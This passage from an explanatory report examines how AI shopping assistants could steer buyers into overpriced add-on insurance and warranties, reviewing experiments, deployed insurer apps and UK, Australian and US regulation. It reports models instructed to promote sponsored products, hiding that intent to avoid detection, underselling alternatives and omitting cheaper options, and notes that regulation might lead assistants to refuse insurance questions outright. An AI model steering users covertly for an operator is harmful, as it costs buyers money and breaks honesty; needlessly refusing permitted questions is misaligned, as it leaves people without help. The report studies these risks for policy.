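Labels and an advance warning lowered that share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The data would also fit a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would leave roughly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The labels did help people recognise which books the model was promoting, so many participants apparently noticed the sponsorship and followed the recommendation anyway. Werner and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4 and hypothetical purchases, where steering still worked on the 61% of participants who noticed it.

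When the model had to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people but was much harder to catch. A seller worried about complaints might well accept that trade-off.

The models praised the sponsored books and undersold the others. They described the unsponsored books more briefly and with more caveats, and these two habits were most strongly associated with a participant choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary the tactics at random, so they can't show that the habits caused the choice. The models rarely fabricated anything outright.

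The equivalent in a warranty sale would be to undersell the option of not buying. An assistant could do this without exaggerating anything about the plan, for example by describing it in four warm sentences and then adding that "some people prefer to take the risk".

The bookshop experiment shows influence more clearly than harm. Because the software picked the sponsored books at random, they were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the model had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

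### When nobody told the model to sell

A model can change what people buy even if its operator doesn't intend it to. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that about 26% of models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the sentiment of the original. They then showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read a summary said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original.

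The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the gap of 32 percentage points doesn't show the effect of a typical summary. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Most of the distorted summaries would therefore have made the product sound less appealing. The models were also mostly small, and old by current standards.

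The researchers also found that about 10% of the summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. This may matter more for insurance, because policy documents often describe the benefits first and the exclusions later. A summary with this fault could make a protection plan look broader than it is. The researchers did not test contracts, and a current model would probably do better.

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) measured real spending by giving 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

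People with any of the three assistants spent more than people who searched for themselves. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings, though ratings are a crude measure of value for money. Zac and Gal think people spent more partly because Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the assistants favoured well-known brands, which tend to cost more. If assistants did the same with cover, they might send people to the manufacturer's own plan or a famous insurer when a cheaper policy would do. Participants with an assistant also reported less trust than those who searched, so distrust alone may not stop buyers from spending more.

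### What companies have deployed

Insurers have started to put apps inside ChatGPT, though the best-documented ones do little selling there. *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app* (Hughes, 2026) describes Aviva as the first major UK insurer to launch one. The app asks a few questions, such as the customer's address and whether they want to insure the building, its contents or both, and returns a price for one of Aviva's own home insurance policies. According to Aviva (2026), customers who want to buy follow a link to its website, where they choose any extra cover and how to pay. In June Aviva added an initial quote for life insurance, which customers also apply for and buy on its website.

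The chat produces a quote for the main policy, and the add-ons appear later on a web page. This protects customers from a persuasive chatbot when they choose add-ons, but it also keeps the late offer that makes add-ons so profitable. The app gives a price from only one insurer, so it doesn't replace shopping around.

The pet insurer ManyPets and Ageas, through Esure, also have apps in ChatGPT. So do the comparison services Experian and MoneySuperMarket, which could in principle help customers find cheaper cover. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution* describes the general pattern as "converse here, transact elsewhere" and notes that Experian sends users to its own website to complete a purchase.

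Maier, Sopa and colleagues report that Google introduced adverts in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Goodie, a marketing company, reports that ChatGPT's adverts appear below its answers and that OpenAI has promised to keep the answers independent of the adverts.

If OpenAI keeps that promise, ChatGPT's adverts are much closer to the bookshop's prominent placement, which had little effect, than to its persuasive chatbot. But they could still sway people who are already worried. Someone who asks why their washing machine is making a grinding noise is thinking about breakdowns, so an advert for appliance cover below the answer could influence them even if the model doesn't promote it.

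Walmart, the US supermarket chain, has an assistant called Sparky that helps people as they shop. Shoppers who use it have baskets about 35% larger than those who don't, the Star-Telegram reports. This is a correlation, and people planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help. The newspaper's writer asked Sparky for a taco dinner and got options at $5.23 and $6.70 a serving. When the writer asked for something cheaper, Sparky immediately offered a $3.66 option that it had left out of its first answer.

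A shop that sells protection plans can have its assistant offer them in the same conversation as the appliance. The buyer would then get an offer late in the purchase from an assistant that can answer every objection. To show that the assistant steers buyers, researchers would need to see its instructions or compare its answers with those of a similar assistant whose operator has no stake in the sale. Larger orders and the mention of a plan in a chat are not evidence of steering.

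### From books and funds to insurance

In the experiments on books and funds, everyone had to pick a book or a provider, whereas a shopper can decline a warranty. Persuading someone to buy a product they could do without is probably harder than persuading them to switch between two similar ones. Participants who used the chatbots also had to talk to them, while a real customer can close the window.

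Other differences make insurance buyers easier to steer than fund investors. In the fund experiment, the chatbot misled many investors even though they could see both fees and had all the information they needed to work out the answer. A warranty buyer usually doesn't know the failure rate, so they can't check what the assistant says about the risk. The assistant can also play on the buyer's fear of breakdowns, whereas investors have no similar fear of a 3% management fee.

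Buyers also get little chance to learn from a bad purchase. About 93% of people who buy the $100 warranty, and 99% of those who buy a three-year GAP policy, never claim, so they don't find out how well the cover pays, whereas a reader can judge a book recommendation within a few chapters. Most of them may feel that they paid for peace of mind and got it. The operator's main commercial reason for restraint is that bad advice can lose users' trust, and this reason is weaker when users never discover that the advice was bad.

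Customer ratings would not reveal much of this steering either. In the fund experiment, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is real but small, and a retailer that saw only the second score would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Greubel and colleagues cite direct evidence that commission distorts the insurance advice people give. In a study of the Indian life insurance market, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar found that agents on commission recommended unsuitable products that were strictly worse than the alternatives. An AI model earns no commission, but the flight experiments show that a line in its instructions can have a similar effect.

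An assistant with a sales target could therefore probably sell more overpriced cover, but the effect could be much larger or smaller than the 30 points in the fund experiment. Televisions may be the easiest case, because many buyers already overestimate the failure rate and the assistant only has to avoid correcting them. Customers would then have no false statement to complain about, and perhaps no sales pitch either.

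## What add-on insurance rules imply for AI

Regulators have spent about twenty years trying to fix add-on insurance. They first changed how sellers make the offer, and later published figures on what policies pay back or targeted poor products directly. They designed the sales rules for a person facing a salesperson or a web page, so some of them may stop working when software does the buying. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on AI, so any account of how they would apply to an assistant or a purchasing agent is inference.

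### Pre-ticked boxes

The UK banned pre-ticked cover in two stages. Regulations from 2013, which implemented an EU directive, stopped sellers of ordinary goods and services from pre-selecting paid extras, such as travel insurance with a plane ticket. They didn't apply when the main purchase was a financial product, so a driver could still buy legal expenses cover by failing to untick a box on a car insurance form. The FCA proposed closing this gap in 2015, and its ban took effect in April 2016. The proposal covered any add-on, financial or not, that an authorised firm sells alongside a regulated financial product.

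No evaluation appears to have measured the ban's effect on sales, but the FCA's earlier figures on motor legal expenses insurance allow a rough guess. Of the firms it surveyed, 58% pre-selected the cover. If those firms sold it to 80% of their customers and the others sold it to 40%, overall take-up was about 63%. Without pre-selection, take-up would fall to 40%, cutting sales by more than a third. The true effect was probably smaller, because 80% was the highest rate recorded with pre-selection.

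Defenders of pre-selection usually say it protects people who would want the cover but wouldn't think to ask for it. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions relies on the same logic, which can be a good argument when the default is a good product, but not when it is a policy that pays back a tenth of its premiums. The FCA accepted convenience as a reason to leave some practices alone, and proposed to exempt free products, automatic renewal of add-ons that the customer had once chosen, and bundles that customers can't buy without the cover.

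A purchasing agent's default settings could have the same effect as a pre-ticked box. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a washing machine for up to $700, and the agent finds one for $580 with the $100 warranty on offer. If the agent accepts "recommended protection" by default whenever it fits the budget, the user ends up with cover they never chose. Over twenty such purchases, the warranties would cost $1,440 more than the expected repairs. The existing ban on pre-ticked boxes might not apply, because it covers the seller's form, and the seller would have received an active "yes" from the agent.

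The obvious equivalent of the ban is an agent that declines optional cover unless the user has given it permission to buy. A limit based on the size of the possible loss would work better than a spending limit alone, which would let warranties through because they are cheap next to the appliance. Someone with reasonable savings could tell the agent to refuse cover for anything they could replace for under $1,000 and to ask about the rest. The agent would then refuse the appliance warranty but still ask the user about a fire or flood policy.

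The exemptions could matter more for agents than for people. An agent given permission once to insure a phone might renew the policy every year without the user reviewing it. If sellers found that agents always decline optional cover, they could include the cover in the price of the product.

The FCA also worried that some customers would lack the confidence to decline cover that a company seemed to have decided they needed. People who regard an AI assistant as an expert may be even less willing to change its defaults.

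### Waiting periods

Since September 2015, UK car dealers have had to follow a deferred sale rule, which forces a delay between the sale of a car and the sale of GAP insurance as an add-on. The dealer must give the buyer certain information, including that GAP insurance is available elsewhere, and can complete the sale only after two clear days. A buyer who comes back on their own initiative can complete it a day sooner.

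In its 2018 evaluation, the FCA estimated that the delay had cut add-on GAP sales by roughly a fifth, and it saw signs that buyers were shopping around more. The FCA had earlier estimated that buyers overpaid for this product by £76 million to £121 million a year. If the people who no longer bought the add-on were typical buyers, and none of them overpaid elsewhere, the delay saved them about £15 million to £24 million a year.

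Most buyers still bought from the dealer, though, and the delay seems to have done little to improve the value of their policies. In 2022, seven years after the rule began, GAP insurance paid back only about 7% of premiums.

An obvious objection to a delay is that the buyer drives away without cover and could crash before it ends. This is true, but the risk is tiny. With a 0.3% yearly chance of a claim and an average payout of around £3,300, the expected loss over even a four-day delay is

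0.003 × (4 / 365) × £3,300 ≈ £0.11

A second objection is that the rule is unfair to dealers, because an online specialist that sells only GAP insurance doesn't have to wait. But dealers already had a large advantage from being with the customer during the car sale, and the FCA introduced the delay to reduce it.

Australia adopted a broader version in October 2021. Its deferred sales model covers most add-on insurance and prevents the seller from offering it for four days after the buyer has committed to the main purchase and received a standard notice. The government exempted some products, including comprehensive car insurance. No published evaluation appears to isolate the model's effect, and doing so would be difficult because some insurers had already stopped selling through car dealers after ASIC's investigation.

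UK authorities chose a different kind of delay for extended warranties on electrical goods. A 2005 order requires shops to show the warranty's price beside the product, keep a quote open for 30 days and give a full refund to buyers who cancel within 45 days and haven't claimed. The claims ratio rose from about 20% to 50% after changes like these, which is encouraging, but a comparison over time can't show how much of the rise they caused.

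A delay helps people partly because the urge to buy fades and many buyers never come back. But if a buyer tells an agent on Monday to take the GAP policy as soon as the rules allow, the agent can complete the sale later that week without the buyer thinking about it again. The UK allows a shorter wait for buyers who return on their own initiative, and this might become the normal route if an automatic request from an agent counts as the buyer's initiative. A regulator could close this loophole by requiring the person to confirm the purchase after the delay.

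The same two-day delay could be very useful to an assistant that works for the buyer. In the FCA's 2014 figures, a GAP policy that cost about £300 from a dealer cost £140 elsewhere. An assistant might find the cheaper policy in less than a minute, but the buyer needs the two days because few people stop to consult an assistant while signing for a car. An assistant with access to the buyer's email could spot the dealer's notice and send a comparison without being asked.

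A cancellation period may suit assistants even better. It lets a buyer who accepted the warranty at the till ask an assistant about it that evening and still get the $100 back. An agent could also check every new warranty automatically and ask the user whether to cancel.

### Published claims data

The FCA began publishing data on the value of some insurance products in a 2017 pilot, and made reporting compulsory for a wider range of products in 2021. Because the industry objected to claims ratios, the FCA also publishes other figures, such as how often insurers accept claims.

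It is hard to say that publishing the data has improved prices. Personal accident add-ons pay back more than they did in 2014, but gadget insurance got worse between 2024 and 2025, while the data was public. Probably few shoppers have ever looked at it.

An assistant could look up the claims ratio, the share of premiums paid back in claims, every time. Suppose a shopper asks about a £60 policy on a £600 phone. Gadget insurance had a claims ratio of 36% in 2025, so the expected payout is about £21.60, and the shopper pays the other £38.40 to be rid of the risk. The policy would break even at a 10% chance of losing the whole phone. Multiplying that 10% by the claims ratio gives an implied chance of 3.6% (or a higher chance of smaller claims). This gives the assistant a rough estimate of the risk without failure data on that phone, which it usually lacks.

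This estimate is reliable only if the policy is typical of gadget insurance. Published figures can also be misleading. In 2024, a pause in sales pushed the claims ratio for GAP insurance to 104%, which a careless assistant might have taken to mean that the insurance was a bargain. An assistant also needs to take into account that a low ratio can be acceptable on a fire policy. Warranties that don't legally count as insurance are missing from the data, so an assistant has no figures to look up for many of the plans that shops sell.

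### Fair value and the 2024 pause

Since October 2021, UK insurers and the firms that distribute their policies have had to check that each product offers fair value, and to fix it or stop selling it if it doesn't. The Consumer Duty, which began in July 2023, extended a similar requirement across retail financial services. These duties shift some of the work of spotting bad policies from buyers to firms, which have to justify selling them.

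In September 2023 the FCA told firms to prove that their GAP insurance was fair value. In February 2024 it announced that insurers with about 80% of the market had agreed to pause sales. Some firms had been paying up to 70% of the premium in commission. Firms resumed sales later that year after making changes, including cutting commission. It is too early to tell from recent claims ratios how much better value the new policies are.

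One objection is that a pause also stops people from buying cover they need. Someone who owes far more than their car is worth and has no savings may have good reason to buy GAP insurance, and the pause left them with fewer places to get it for a few months.

Fair-value duties probably transfer to AI better than any of the other remedies, because they don't depend on who or what makes the sale, and they work even if nobody detects that an assistant is steering customers. Suppose a persuasive assistant gets an extra 30 of every 100 customers to buy a £300 GAP policy with £30 of expected claims, which is about the size of the effect in the experiment with two index funds. Together, those 30 customers would lose £8,100 on average. If the fair-value rules had pushed the price down to £60, they would lose £900.

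The duties are also limited to firms and products that the FCA regulates, so they don't apply to a shop's service plan that isn't insurance. And a product can be fair value for its intended customers but useless to a particular buyer, as GAP insurance is for someone who owns an old car outright. An assistant that sold it to that buyer could harm them even if the price was reasonable.

### Car add-ons in the United States

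US rules are weaker at the national level. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, issued a rule that would have required car dealers to get a buyer's express, informed consent before charging for an add-on, and would have banned add-ons that don't benefit the buyer. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025 because the FTC had skipped a procedural step. The FTC can still sue individual dealers for deceptive or unfair practices. California passed its own version in 2025, effective October 2026. Neither text settles whether an AI purchasing agent's default setting could count as the buyer's informed consent, and dealers would have an interest in arguing that it does.

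### Who answers for bad advice

In the UK, responsibility depends on who runs the assistant and what it does.

| Assistant | Likely position in the UK |
|---|---|
| An insurer's or broker's own assistant | The firm keeps all its duties to the FCA |
| A shop's assistant selling a warranty that isn't insurance | General consumer law applies to the shop |
| A general-purpose assistant that explains cover | Probably outside the FCA's perimeter |
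| A general-purpose assistant that recommends or arranges a policy for payment | The operator may need authorisation |

The first row is the clearest. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator holds a firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built the AI or bought it. An insurer is therefore responsible if its model recommends useless cover, just as it would be if a call centre it had hired did so.

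The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar approach to shops. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, holds businesses responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Consumer law covers the warranties that fair-value duties miss, but it mostly targets misleading or unfair selling, so a shop whose AI assistant honestly sells a $100 warranty with a $28 expected payout may not have broken any rule.

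General-purpose assistants are the difficult case because they can move from explaining insurance to recommending it within two sentences. The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities the FCA supervises and those it does not. Advising on or arranging insurance falls inside it when a business does this for payment, but explaining what GAP insurance covers does not. If an assistant's operator received a referral fee from an insurer, it would be much easier to argue that the operator needs authorisation.

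A customer's options for redress after wrong advice depend on who provides the assistant. Suppose a British traveller relies on the US rule about medical conditions that assistants gave in the Which? test, and an insurer refuses the traveller's claim as a result. If the advice came from an authorised broker's assistant, the traveller could complain to the broker and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If it came from a general-purpose assistant, the traveller would probably have to rely on consumer law or go to court against the operator.

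### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), came out on 6 July 2026 and drew on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey. About 26% of UK adults trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and many did not realise they might have no formal route to redress.

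Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by how much the human still does. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool. At the second, they work with it, and at the third, it recommends and they decide. At the fourth, it prepares an action for them to approve, and at the fifth, it acts alone within set limits while they monitor the results.

The review finds that existing rules work fairly well at the lower levels, but that some become difficult to apply sooner than others. The Consumer Duty becomes harder to apply from the fourth level, where firms may struggle to show that a customer understood and agreed to a purchase. Problems with the regulatory perimeter begin earlier. At the second level, an assistant can already influence a choice by how it compares and ranks options, and by the third its recommendations may look like regulated advice from an unregulated source.

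This suggests that the perimeter is already the more urgent problem for extended warranties and add-on insurance. A shopper who asks a general assistant about a protection plan is at the second or third level today, while agents that buy and renew cover on their own are only beginning to appear.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt management. Insurance is not on that list, or on a second list of areas where the boundary between advice and guidance causes problems.

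This omission is odd, because insurance appears elsewhere in the same work. Insurance News quotes an example in which a consumer asks an agent whether they are paying too much for insurance. The agent explains the policy, compares alternatives, and later switches the consumer to a better product within limits the consumer has set. The FCA could still add insurance to its review, but if it keeps to the list, it will miss purchases that buyers are especially bad at judging and that sellers already offer through AI.

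The proposed review could end in new guidance, a recommendation that the government move the regulatory perimeter, or no change. The FCA can't move the perimeter alone, because the Treasury defines it in legislation.

### The autumn statements

Soon afterwards, peers in the House of Lords challenged the FCA over whether its rules should cover platforms such as ChatGPT, as Hughes (2026) reported on 2 September in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. Eight days later, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the FCA was considering a review of whether its regulatory perimeter needs to expand.

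The FCA's October guidance covered firms it already regulates. It gave examples of good and poor practice with AI and warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). An insurer that uses another company's model as its sales assistant has this problem, because an update to the model could change what customers hear about the policy.

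On 30 October the FCA, the CMA and the UK's data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, complaining that AI companies' engagement with them had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

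The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. Albu reports that the FCA is mainly worried about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation, and the FCA said it would use its powers against anyone offering regulated services without permission. Albu lists activities that may need authorisation, including financial promotions, financial advice and credit broking. Insurance is again not mentioned, though advising on it and arranging it are also regulated activities.

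Two of the expectations Albu describes apply directly to add-ons. First, firms should prepare for customers who send an agent by working out how to recognise one, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. An insurer that met this expectation would check that an agent had permission to buy GAP insurance before accepting its agreement. This comes close to a ban on pre-ticked boxes for agents, except that it places the duty on the seller.

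Second, the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards will probably matter more, because sponsorship labels barely reduced steering in the bookshop experiment, and a general warning that AI can make mistakes is even less informative than a label.

In its most recent statement, on 30 November, the FCA again set out good and poor practice for firms and said that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). None of these statements creates new rules for AI. The FCA has said that it does not plan any and will rely on its existing frameworks.

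### Should the perimeter expand?

The first argument for expanding it is that a general assistant can talk millions of people into or out of insurance, and most of them would have no ombudsman to turn to if the advice was bad. Mills adds that competition is uneven for regulated firms, which say the rules stop them from giving the kind of personal recommendation that an unregulated chatbot gives freely.

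Mills expects AI assistants to have subscription tiers, referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing, and warns that business models that closely resemble regulated selling could become established before anyone supervises them. Add-on insurance is a good reason to take this warning seriously, because commissions of 50% or more were normal in parts of that market for years before regulators acted, and by then many dealers and insurers depended on them.

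The main case against expansion is that people could lose free guidance. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and nobody pays an adviser to discuss a £60 phone policy. If every answer about insurance exposed an AI company to regulatory fines and customer claims, the company might program its assistant to refuse such questions or refer people to a professional. Shoppers at the till would then hear only from the salesperson. In its response to the review, the consumer group Which? said that AI tools could reduce search costs and match people to better products if companies design them for consumers, but it also warned of misleading information and exploitative personalisation.

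Opponents can also argue that the perimeter already works. It covers activities regardless of the technology used, so a company that starts arranging insurance through a chatbot for a fee needs permission today. Mills agrees that this approach is broadly sound and found no sign that technology companies want to make financial services a core business. In TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, some of the industry group's members insist that any clarification of existing duties must not become prescriptive rules in practice.

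How much harm free guidance can do depends on the kind of cover. Suppose an assistant talks 1,000 people out of the $100 appliance warranty, saving them an expected $72,000 in total. If it also wrongly talks 36 households out of the flood policy from the earlier example, which was worth about $2,000 a year more to each household than its price, those mistakes cancel the saving within a year. A low error rate therefore matters much more for cover against ruinous losses. For cover against small losses, even fairly unreliable free advice can be worth having, and heavy regulation could easily do more harm than good.

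This points towards a narrower change than regulating every general assistant. The government could leave unpaid explanations alone and regulate an assistant when its operator earns money from a policy it recommends, or when it buys or cancels cover for the user. The Designated Activities Regime, which Mills mentions, might suit this because it lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring full authorisation. The narrower approach would leave some bad advice without redress, since an unpaid assistant could still tell a household to drop its flood cover. It would also need a workable definition of payment, because an operator can profit from a recommendation through advertising without taking a commission.

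Mills also recommends a public-interest service that would use AI to help people with financial decisions. If it worked well, it would weaken the objection about free guidance, because people could still use it if commercial assistants stopped answering. But it would need to cover small insurance purchases and be quick enough to use in a shop.

Expanding the FCA's perimeter for insurance would still not cover many of the extended warranties that shops sell, because those contracts aren't legally insurance. For these warranties, it might be more useful to require sellers to publish claims ratios and failure rates, which any assistant could look up.
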